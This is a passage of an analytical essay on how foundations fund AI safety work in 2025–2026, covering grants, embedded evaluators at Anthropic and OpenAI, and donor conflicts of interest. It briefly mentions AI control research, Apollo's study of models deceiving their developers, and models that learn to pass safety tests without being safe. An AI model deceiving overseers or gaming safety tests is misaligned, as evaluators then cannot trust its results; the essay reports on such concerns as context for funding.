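Governments have less excuse for not collecting this data, since they already publish statistics on trade and employment, and the British government has cited Epoch's work. A statistics office might take years to agree on a definition of a frontier model, but it could compel companies to answer its questions, which Epoch cannot. Foundations pay for public data mainly because they started first and governments have not yet replaced them.

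### Policy research and advocacy

Governments commission plenty of policy research. Coefficient has supported work at RAND and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on protecting models from theft and building controls into AI chips. A defence ministry might well have paid for either. Advocacy is less suited to government funding, because an organisation that depends on a ministry's grants will find it hard to campaign against that ministry's policy.

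Companies spend their lobbying money on their own interests. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, and ways to switch systems off. A company might support one of these if its rivals had to obey it too, as Amodei did when he proposed a compulsory wait, but it is unlikely to fund a campaign that would put it out of business.

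In this kind of work it also matters which foundation pays. Open Philanthropy explained in 2025 that an American conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European law benefits from European ones. A dollar from Good Ventures could be less useful to such groups than one from another donor. The Astralis Foundation, a British charity with a Swedish sister organisation, draws on more than a dozen donors in several countries. It takes no money from governments, the major AI companies or those companies' employees.

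Coefficient sometimes buys shares in AI and biosecurity companies whose work it wants to support, and it tries to keep these investments from compromising its policy grants. Manifund reports that since October 2026, Coefficient's stated default has been to give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures gains from policies that help those companies. This would not by itself remove a conflict that came from a donor's personal holdings.

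### Alignment research outside the companies

Coefficient's largest grant for AI safety went to Resolution, a new nonprofit. Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, is its co-founder and chief scientist, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him. The grant is worth up to $160 million. Of that, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs.

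Resolution wants strong reasons to believe that a superintelligent system will be safe before anyone trains one. It argues that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to provide those reasons. A method may work on every existing model and still fail on one that is smarter than the people testing it. Irving expects a "phase shift" as models surpass human intelligence, according to the summary of his interview with Tom Reed.

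Irving's team will therefore combine experiments with mathematical theory, and use AI systems to do part of the theoretical work. One advantage of theory is that researchers can check each step of a proof that an AI system proposes, whereas a high score on a safety test may only show that a model has learned to pass it. But researchers may learn little about a real system from a correct proof about a simplified one, as critics of ARIA's Safeguarded AI also point out.

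Resolution describes its projects as bets that could all fail, so the grant is an example of hits-based giving. It is larger than any Karnofsky could have offered in 2016. Companies have little reason to pay for theory that rivals can use, though some contribute a little through the Alignment Project.

Governments also fund similar research, so the foundation's contribution is to give a large sum to a single group. The Alignment Project's £27 million would average £450,000 for each of its first 60 projects if all of it were spent on them. AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers American universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. With $108 million, Resolution can hire a large group of theorists and engineers who work together every day. Many small grants cover more ideas, and would be the better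 choice if nobody can tell which idea is promising.

Public bodies sometimes take up research that a foundation supported first. Redwood Research, a small nonprofit, pioneered AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to defeat the precautions. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) paid for some of the early work, and the British institute now studies the subject too. Still, in 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

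Other groups have avoided depending on one donor. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the companies' joint AI Safety Fund and others. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it argued that several funders would protect its independence while it worked with companies and governments.

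### Twelve days and six weeks

In 2016 Karnofsky recommended philanthropy for its patience. Coefficient now emphasizes speed more. It approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, start an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. Resolution's much larger grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

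Coefficient got faster by shortening its investigations and moving decisions closer to the staff who know each field. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides its main investigator, whereas in 2018 both Karnofsky and Tuna had to approve grants.

The hurry is due to a change in forecasts. The head of Coefficient's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in September 2026 that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years, though they were uncertain and thought most of the work was worth funding even if it took longer. Organisations also need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today may achieve more than a dollar in two years. Coefficient also expects many new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready for their money.

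A funder's speed depends on how it chooses to work. Schmidt Sciences, another private foundation, had promised decisions on two calls for AI safety proposals by summer 2026 but had announced no winners by 1 November, according to Manifund. BlueDot Impact, the training organisation, now also gives grants, and decides on requests for up to $20,000 in five days on average. Governments can also move quickly when ministers want them to, as Britain did with its taskforce in 2023. But a public research competition usually has to advertise, wait for applications and convene reviewers before it pays anyone.

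A fast decision leaves less time to find a proposal's flaws. The conditions on Resolution's last $52 million protect Coefficient if Resolution cannot recruit or does not need the computing power, but not if its research is well staffed and produces no useful results. That risk is easier to accept if other funders are backing different ideas.

Coefficient still considers staff time the main limit on its work, as Karnofsky did when he was looking for his first AI grants. Manifund counted 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams. If they committed $1 billion in a year, each would handle more than $23 million on average, which helps explain both the larger grants and the shorter investigations.

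### Computing power, pay and access

The companies have far more computing power than any nonprofit. Resolution's entire $160 million would cover about a day and a half of Anthropic's average daily spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Resolution plans to use AI systems for reasoning and to run small and medium-sized experiments, and has ruled out large training runs. This plan suits theory much better than it suits research on how dangerous behaviour develops while a frontier model is in training.

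Foundations are trying to narrow the gap. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, and in July 2026 gave Epoch $600,000 for that purpose. Companies can donate their own products. In October the chip maker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. The gift is worth more than Resolution's grant, but NVIDIA also sells the chips that those agents run on.

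Pay is another obstacle. Resolution says its salaries are well above those at most nonprofits and universities, but it will not match the equity that frontier labs give their staff. Barnes said fundraising limited METR's recruitment to some degree because pay at AI companies had risen so steeply. Donors can attract hesitant candidates by funding higher salaries, but each hire then costs more. In September 2026 Coefficient also launched Project Tailwind, which invites people to found new AI safety organisations and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient thinks many employees of AI companies could achieve more by starting such projects than by staying.

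Access to models is harder to obtain because only the companies can grant it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, to a version without some of the usual restrictions, and to the raw text of the model's reasoning. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results (METR 2026), a condition that more money from donors would not have changed.

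### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Testing a finished model shortly before release can miss the most serious problems. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also pointed out that the danger depends on a company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Outsiders can examine those only from inside the company.

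Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside assessors the kind of access that employees have, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun with a team from METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) said the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but assessors could study the evidence and tell the public what they concluded. Anthropic wanted the assessors to be expert in frontier models and independent, which includes holding no shares in the company.

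OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (another nonprofit evaluator) and the interpretability company Goodfire. The published terms show that "embedded" can mean very different things.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with ongoing access promised | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
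| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance | Redactions of confidential information; extra rules for what employees say | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

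METR's staff have Anthropic laptops and office space, and Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can redact customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

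OpenAI's terms are tighter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September, before choosing the assessors, OpenAI listed principles it wanted them to follow, including giving it time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's staff must approve everyone Transluce sends, and they decide on any request for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, including any parts the public cannot see.

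Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so, which lets readers see that something is missing, though not what it is. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential.

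In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), outside researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily, but he agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work, because its findings were mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

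Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. Gyges, who wrote before the scheme's terms were published, found the comparison badly misleading. Bank examiners work for the state and a bank cannot dismiss them, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR whenever it liked. METR also had about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, accepted free use of the AI companies' models, and had close social ties to their staff.

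The October terms address part of this criticism, because a company that cannot veto a report has less control than Gyges feared. METR soon published an assessment that caused Anthropic some discomfort, estimating in November that progress on Anthropic's models had roughly doubled in speed. NPR reported that this had increased concern about AI that builds its own successors. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that the material could help other developers move faster, so readers could not check METR's conclusion.

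Donations are valuable because they let an assessor refuse a company's fees, but they don't give it a right of access to the company. A foundation can reduce the resulting pressure on assessors by funding several, so that no single one decides what the public learns about a company. It can also pay lawyers to negotiate better terms of access. Only a government can stop a company from withdrawing access after a critical report.

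### The reasons of 2016 and the reasons of 2026

Some of Karnofsky's reasons still hold. Nobody can earn much by giving away data on AI or proving theorems that rivals can use, so profit remains a poor guide to whether the work is worth doing. Tolerance of failure also still matters, since few other funders would put $160 million into a group whose projects might all fail. States can take such risks too, as ARIA has, though so far with smaller sums.

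Governments' fear of ridicule no longer explains much, now that a prime minister discusses loss of control over AI in Parliament. Governments' embarrassment about AI risk stopped being a valid reason for donors to fund a project around 2023, and it isn't one in 2026. The whole field was once neglected, but neglect now varies by project, which is a reason for donors to look closely at each one.

Foundations have become somewhat less patient and more focused on acting quickly. They still fund long projects. Epoch's three-year grant gives it time to build, and some theoretical work may need longer. But Karnofsky was planning for a danger that might be 20 years away, while his successors are planning for one that could arrive in less time than it takes to finish a doctorate. Foundations can take either approach because they don't answer to shareholders or voters and can decide for themselves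 how quickly to act.

The most important new reason for foundations to pay is independence. In the earlier invented example of comparative advantage, a state could take the foundation's place by becoming better at speculative research. But a company cannot become a disinterested judge of its own models by getting better at testing them, and a government cannot fund a truly independent campaign against its own policies. This makes the case for private money more durable in evaluation and advocacy than in technical research, where states and companies can catch up. In 2016 a rich technology investor only had to be willing to pay for unpopular research, but by 2026 anyone paying for an evaluation of an AI company also needed to have no stake in the result.

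## How free foundations turned out to be

As the 2016 argument assumed, Open Philanthropy had no voters or shareholders to satisfy. But its staff needed the agreement of Tuna and Moskovitz, whose money they were giving away, and in 2024 the couple withdrew it for some kinds of work.

### Good Ventures narrows its giving

Good Ventures announced that year that it was leaving a handful of smaller causes, which together received less than 5% of its annual grants. By default it would not enter new causes in the near term, though it kept all its main programmes. The foundation had expanded quickly, and each new cause took more of its leaders' time and energy than they had planned. They wanted to support fewer strategies and feel "more bought in" to them. Good Ventures stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and that it was very likely giving up significant chances to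 do good.

The announcement did not list the causes, but a commenter who knew the animal-welfare field said they included wild animals and farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. Good Ventures also did not plan to fund research on whether AI systems could have interests that people ought to respect, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news in a forum post, *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He called relying so heavily on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes.

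Moskovitz answered critics under the post. He thought "PR risk" described his worries too narrowly, because energy, attention, stress and political influence were all more limited than money. He was willing to live with anxiety about retribution for the couple's national political work, but less willing to keep funding insect welfare when he was not convinced that it did more good than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He also felt responsible for what grantees did, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choice to its staff.

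A donor is entitled to decide this way, but it fits poorly with hits-based giving. Under the 50/40/10 rule of 2018, Karnofsky and Tuna approved some grants whose merits they could only partly see. Moskovitz now preferred to forgo potential value, even when a grant's expected value seemed positive. That could still be the better choice if small grants used up attention that a much larger programme needed. Karnofsky's example with the two $1 million grants included only money and lives, not the donor's patience.

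Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the new policy was closer to a blacklist. In a podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, and Habryka had lost funding himself. But Moskovitz had conceded part of the point in the forum discussion, writing that broad restrictions were needed because judging grants one at a time had not worked.

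The withdrawal hurt some grantees much more than the 5% figure suggests. Good Ventures had funded much of the recent work of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, as part of its support for the animal causes it was now leaving. A staff member described the consequences in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fund the insect research through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The Navigation Fund has not been a dependable substitute in AI safety. Manifund reports that the fund once announced $20 million a year for the field, but the money seems never to have arrived.

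Good Ventures kept funding AI safety, and Moskovitz said the subject deserved more of the couple's attention. In October 2025 Berger reported that they had reopened some of the closed areas. They would now consider, case by case, research on the moral status of AI systems and a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. The restrictions had lasted a little over a year, and a small organisation can lose its staff in that time.

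### Whose money a policy group can take

A day after Berger's update, Open Philanthropy still cited conservative policy groups as an example of promising work that might not suit Good Ventures. It told prospective donors that it could typically recommend AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next dollar in the field. If Good Ventures had been willing and able to fund everything, it would have funded those better grants first. The gap therefore roughly measures the effect of those limits, although the estimate comes from staff who were asking for donations.

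Some of the gap would have remained no matter how adventurous Good Ventures had been. A legislator usually can't check a policy group's advice as directly as a mathematician can check a proof, so she looks at who funds the group to guess what it wants. Because Moskovitz is a prominent Democratic donor, a Republican office may distrust a group he funds, even if its analysis is sound and most conservatives would agree with it.

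A grantee may also limit how much it takes from its largest donor. For example, a think tank could accept no more than half its budget from Good Ventures. If other donors give it $1 million, Good Ventures can give at most $1 million. If a new donor then gives another $1 million, Good Ventures can give another $1 million too. Open Philanthropy described this as an implicit match, and it has occasionally offered explicit ones.

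In policy work, a donor's size can become a handicap. In 2016 it helped that one foundation could pay for nearly everything, because nobody else would. Once AI policy became a political contest, a group that depended on a single rich couple was easier to attack, and more money from the same couple could not solve that problem.

### Slow decisions and too few grantmakers

Open Philanthropy has admitted that it was slow in funding technical safety research, and no donor or politician is known to have caused the delay. Its staff said they were glad that the much smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for some of that research in the meantime. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded that fund in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It has since made more than 150 grants with roughly one full-time employee.

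Open Philanthropy had the same legal freedom as Zhang and far more money, but it was short of staff. In March 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) listed hiring more aggressively for work on global catastrophic risks among the lessons of the previous years. The shortage continued after the organisation became Coefficient Giving. In May 2026 it extended the deadline for a round of AI jobs because too few people had applied. It expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and thought that an unfilled post usually left that money unspent for another year.

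This is puzzling, since well-known safety organisations were still looking for funds, and other funders manage with part-time advisers who have never made a grant before. A grantmaker could presumably have sent $10 million to each of several good groups in an afternoon. Coefficient said that some of those groups wanted money from other funders, for the reasons above. It said that others could do some good with more money, but not enough to justify a grant, or had received a grant recently and were waiting for another review.

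The shortage also followed from the kind of work Coefficient had chosen. Its staff increasingly looked for a gap in the field, sketched an organisation to fill it and recruited a founder, instead of mainly answering applications. Creating organisations this way takes far more staff time per dollar. It may be worth it if nobody else would start the organisation, but it leaves too little time to review every promising application, and Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals to free up staff.

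Other funders give far more money per employee than Coefficient. Manifund expects the Tactical Opportunities Fund to give $40 million in 2026 with one employee, and the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million for AI with three publicly named staff, or about $83 million each. It counts about 75 people working on AI at Coefficient, including a share of support staff, for $1 billion in giving, or about $13 million each. Either Coefficient investigates grants more than it needs to or the others investigate too little, and nobody has compared the results of their grants well enough to say which.

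In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, along with money to run them. By mid-October its careers page listed no open roles. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published that spring, the organisation had said it wanted to expand a great deal but worried about becoming too bureaucratic to change direction, or losing its willingness to bet on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics. Karnofsky had expected these faults in governments, but a foundation can develop them just by getting bigger.

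### The Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund was meant to avoid depending on one person's judgement. It appoints several part-time recommenders, who each draw a curve for every applicant they assess, showing how much good they think each additional dollar would do. Software turns the curves into proposed grants. The funders watch the recommenders argue, then decide how much money each one's choices should get, so a donor can back several competing views.

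In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its first round with a second funder, Moskovitz. The recommenders worked in a main track and two others devoted to freedom and fairness. The main track stayed within the size estimate the fund had published in advance, but the other two far exceeded theirs.

| Track | Estimate | Recommended by mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $10m–$20m | $13.5m |
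| Freedom | $2m–$4m | $31.2m |
| Fairness | $2m–$4m | $8.0m |
| "Synthetic mean" recommender | – | $10.4m |
| Total | $14m–$28m | $63.1m |

Tallinn supplied $34.1 million of the total and Moskovitz $29.0 million. Neither had to explain to anyone why the freedom track had grown to about ten times its expected size. Auditors would probably question a public agency that let a program grow that much.

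But the company that runs the process, Survival and Flourishing Corp, worried about being blamed for some grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it handles and can refuse to handle one. The company invited a panel of outside organisations to give opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. Recommenders were initially told that the panel could approve or veto grants. The company later said that the panel had only ever been advisory, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the confusion.

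Nine organisations joined, and four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, Russell's centre at Berkeley, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All nine had previously worked with the company or received funding through its recommendations. The company particularly wanted advice from groups in the same field as an applicant, which know the subject best but may compete with the applicant for money. It shares their individual opinions only with its own staff and the funders, so applicants cannot answer them.

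The company did not want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. It also tried rules to limit how much of the money went to advocacy. One of the recommenders complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that these rules were confusing, wasted evaluators' time and left groups unsure whether they could apply. Ashkie admitted in September that the process had caused delays and a backlash from evaluators, and that the company had declined to handle some applications evaluators wanted to fund. In October, days after announcing the results, the fund withdrew a recommended grant to one individual over public statements it found contrary to its values.

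Some of this caution is justified, because a grant to people who encourage violence could get someone hurt. The rules on advocacy are harder to defend as a way to prevent harm, since campaigning for a strict law is a normal part of politics and Tallinn's own priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. The company expects to refuse more grants if AI brings more upheaval, which is when unpopular proposals may be most needed.

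The pressure affected who got money and how smoothly they got it, but the total was more than twice the company's highest estimate. The recommender who criticised the process thought its funding decisions were moderately good and the fund clearly better than nothing. Applicants normally waited five months for a decision, although a separate scheme for urgent requests approved over $8 million in April and May.

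The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the oldest in the field, had a similar problem. It closed in August 2026, and its departing managers partly blamed friction with its host charity over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. A small, independent fund was best placed to make these unusual grants.

### Donors whose wealth comes from AI

Coefficient expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's planned public share sale would make giving much easier for them and the company's employees. If AI makes its early investors and staff very rich, the people who profit most from the technology could become the main funders of efforts to restrain it.

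Donors and AI companies have been close from the beginning. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's leading donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Moskovitz also invested. One innocent explanation is that anyone who believed early on that AI would change the world had a reason both to invest in it and to worry about it. But even a donor who starts with honest motives can end up with a fortune that depends on one company's success.

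The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of OpenAI's co-founders, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its grants for AI safety. Suppose a foundation holds $50 billion of shares in an AI company and gives $250 million a year to AI safety. A law that lowered the share price by 1% would cost it $500 million, or two years of those grants. Even selfless staff could oppose the law, or avoid funding its supporters, sincerely believing that they were protecting money for good causes.

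The foundation has not published any AI safety grants that would show how it handles this. Safety researchers cannot apply to it for grants, so outsiders also cannot see whom it turns down. It is hiring people with experience elsewhere, including Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences until July 2026. Critics of OpenAI will be better able to judge the foundation's independence once they see whether it funds any of them.

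Coefficient's policy is to give its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to Manifund, the charity says Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027, though the shares' eventual value is uncertain. Coefficient's staff still have some interest in the companies' success, because many of them want the charity to have more money, but this is a much weaker conflict of interest than owning the shares would create.

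The Astralis Foundation avoids the problem by refusing money from the major AI companies and their employees. It still planned to raise around $100 million in 2026. The rule does not exclude donors who only own shares in AI companies, and excluding them would be difficult because so many rich people own such shares.

How independent a donor with AI wealth can be depends on what she funds and how she holds that wealth. An Anthropic shareholder can fund a mathematical proof without affecting whether it is correct, and she can wait decades for results or accept failure as well as any other donor. She is a poor choice to fund an evaluation of Anthropic or a campaign that targets only its rivals. Selling her shares and spreading the proceeds across the whole market would remove most of the financial conflict, but her friendships and loyalty to former colleagues may still influence her.

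### Private money in public policy

Reich objects that foundations turn private wealth into public influence with little accountability, and this objection applies strongly to AI. How much risk to accept from a technology that affects everyone is a political question, yet for years a few donors decided which dangers researchers studied and who received training. When legislators eventually wanted advice, many of the available experts owed their careers to those donors. Voters had not chosen the donors and could not remove them, and taxpayers had subsidised some of the gifts.

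He himself defends foundations as places to try out ideas that citizens and officials can later accept or reject, which answers part of the criticism. Research on AI control fits this defence because a foundation paid for the early work and the British government then decided for itself whether to continue it. The defence is weaker when a donor pays people to work inside the government, because the donor then has some influence over the decision as well as the idea.

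In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using Open Philanthropy's money to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Afterwards, American critics said they feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards the distant dangers that interested their funder and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also feared that rules designed for extreme risks might favour the large companies to which the funder had ties.

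Supporters could reply that this arrangement is ordinary. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and each office can choose its fellow and ignore the fellow's advice. Congress has few technical experts of its own, and AI companies are eager to fill the gap. Berger and Oehlsen noted in 2025 that the growing value of AI had created new, well-financed opposition to many safety efforts. If the donors withdrew, lawmakers would hear more from companies but no more from ordinary voters.

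This is a good reason for donors to continue, but it does not make them accountable. It helps if legislators know who pays each adviser and can hear from advisers with different funders. Open Philanthropy's policy of keeping AI safety bipartisan was partly meant to protect it from attack, but the policy also reduces the chance that one donor's politics will shape the advice. Moskovitz's fear of retribution shows that donors are not free to ignore politicians, even without formal accountability. Because donors do not face elections, pressure reaches them through threats and publicity instead, which is worse for them and no better for the public.

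### Echo chambers

Karnofsky knew in 2016 that his staff might hear only from people who agreed with them. Some of the people best qualified to advise Open Philanthropy were friends of its staff or hoped for its money. He decided against distancing staff from these people, because a funder looking for rare successes needed its best sources of ideas. He expected staff to disclose their connections, look for the strongest counterarguments and consult colleagues who had no ties to the applicant.

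Campos and Schiff describe the field that resulted as an elite-led project with a distinctive culture, and cite a criticism of AI safety as a "near-monoculture". The field drew heavily on a few overlapping movements, including effective altruism and the rationalists around Yudkowsky's writings. They also point out that some of the feared harms may appear only in the future, so the field gets little feedback on whether its strategy works. In most fields, people who share a mistaken belief eventually run into evidence against it, but donors who share one about superintelligence might spend billions before that happens.

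Berger and Oehlsen replied that Open Philanthropy deliberately supported people who disagreed with it and with one another. They gave the example of two groups it had funded, which both studied whether language models make biological attacks easier. One found that the models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens, while the other, RAND, found no substantial increase in the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy also held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk, and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged Open Philanthropy's thinking.

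These examples show tolerance for disagreement about how large a risk is, but they are weaker evidence of whether the funder would support people who think its whole approach is mistaken. Moskovitz's dealings with Habryka are a better example of that. In 2024 Habryka told Moskovitz publicly that he thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were quite bad for the world. Two years later Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which distributes donors' money much as Tallinn's fund does, and Moskovitz tentatively agreed to put about $5 million into its first round.

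More funders should also make it harder for one group's mistakes to dominate. Open Philanthropy had begun to support other donors on a large scale by the end of 2024, according to its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. A year later it was advising more than 20 people who gave significant sums to AI safety. New donors have arrived independently too. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million, to be spent over three to seven years on individuals and young organisations anywhere in the world.

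Manifund's figures imply that Coefficient supplied about 72% of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. The 2026 share assumes that the OpenAI Foundation gives the $250 million Manifund expects. Without that money, Coefficient's share would be about 62%. The 2025 share is probably a little too high, because Manifund has no figure for Astralis that year.

There are also fewer people making independent judgements than there are funders. Moskovitz is the source of most of Coefficient's money, 46% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and part of Lightcone Commons, where Tallinn is the largest named donor. Some of the new donors take Coefficient's advice on what to fund. An applicant whom Coefficient has rejected can now try a dozen other funders, which was impossible in 2016, but the same two donors may be funding several of them.
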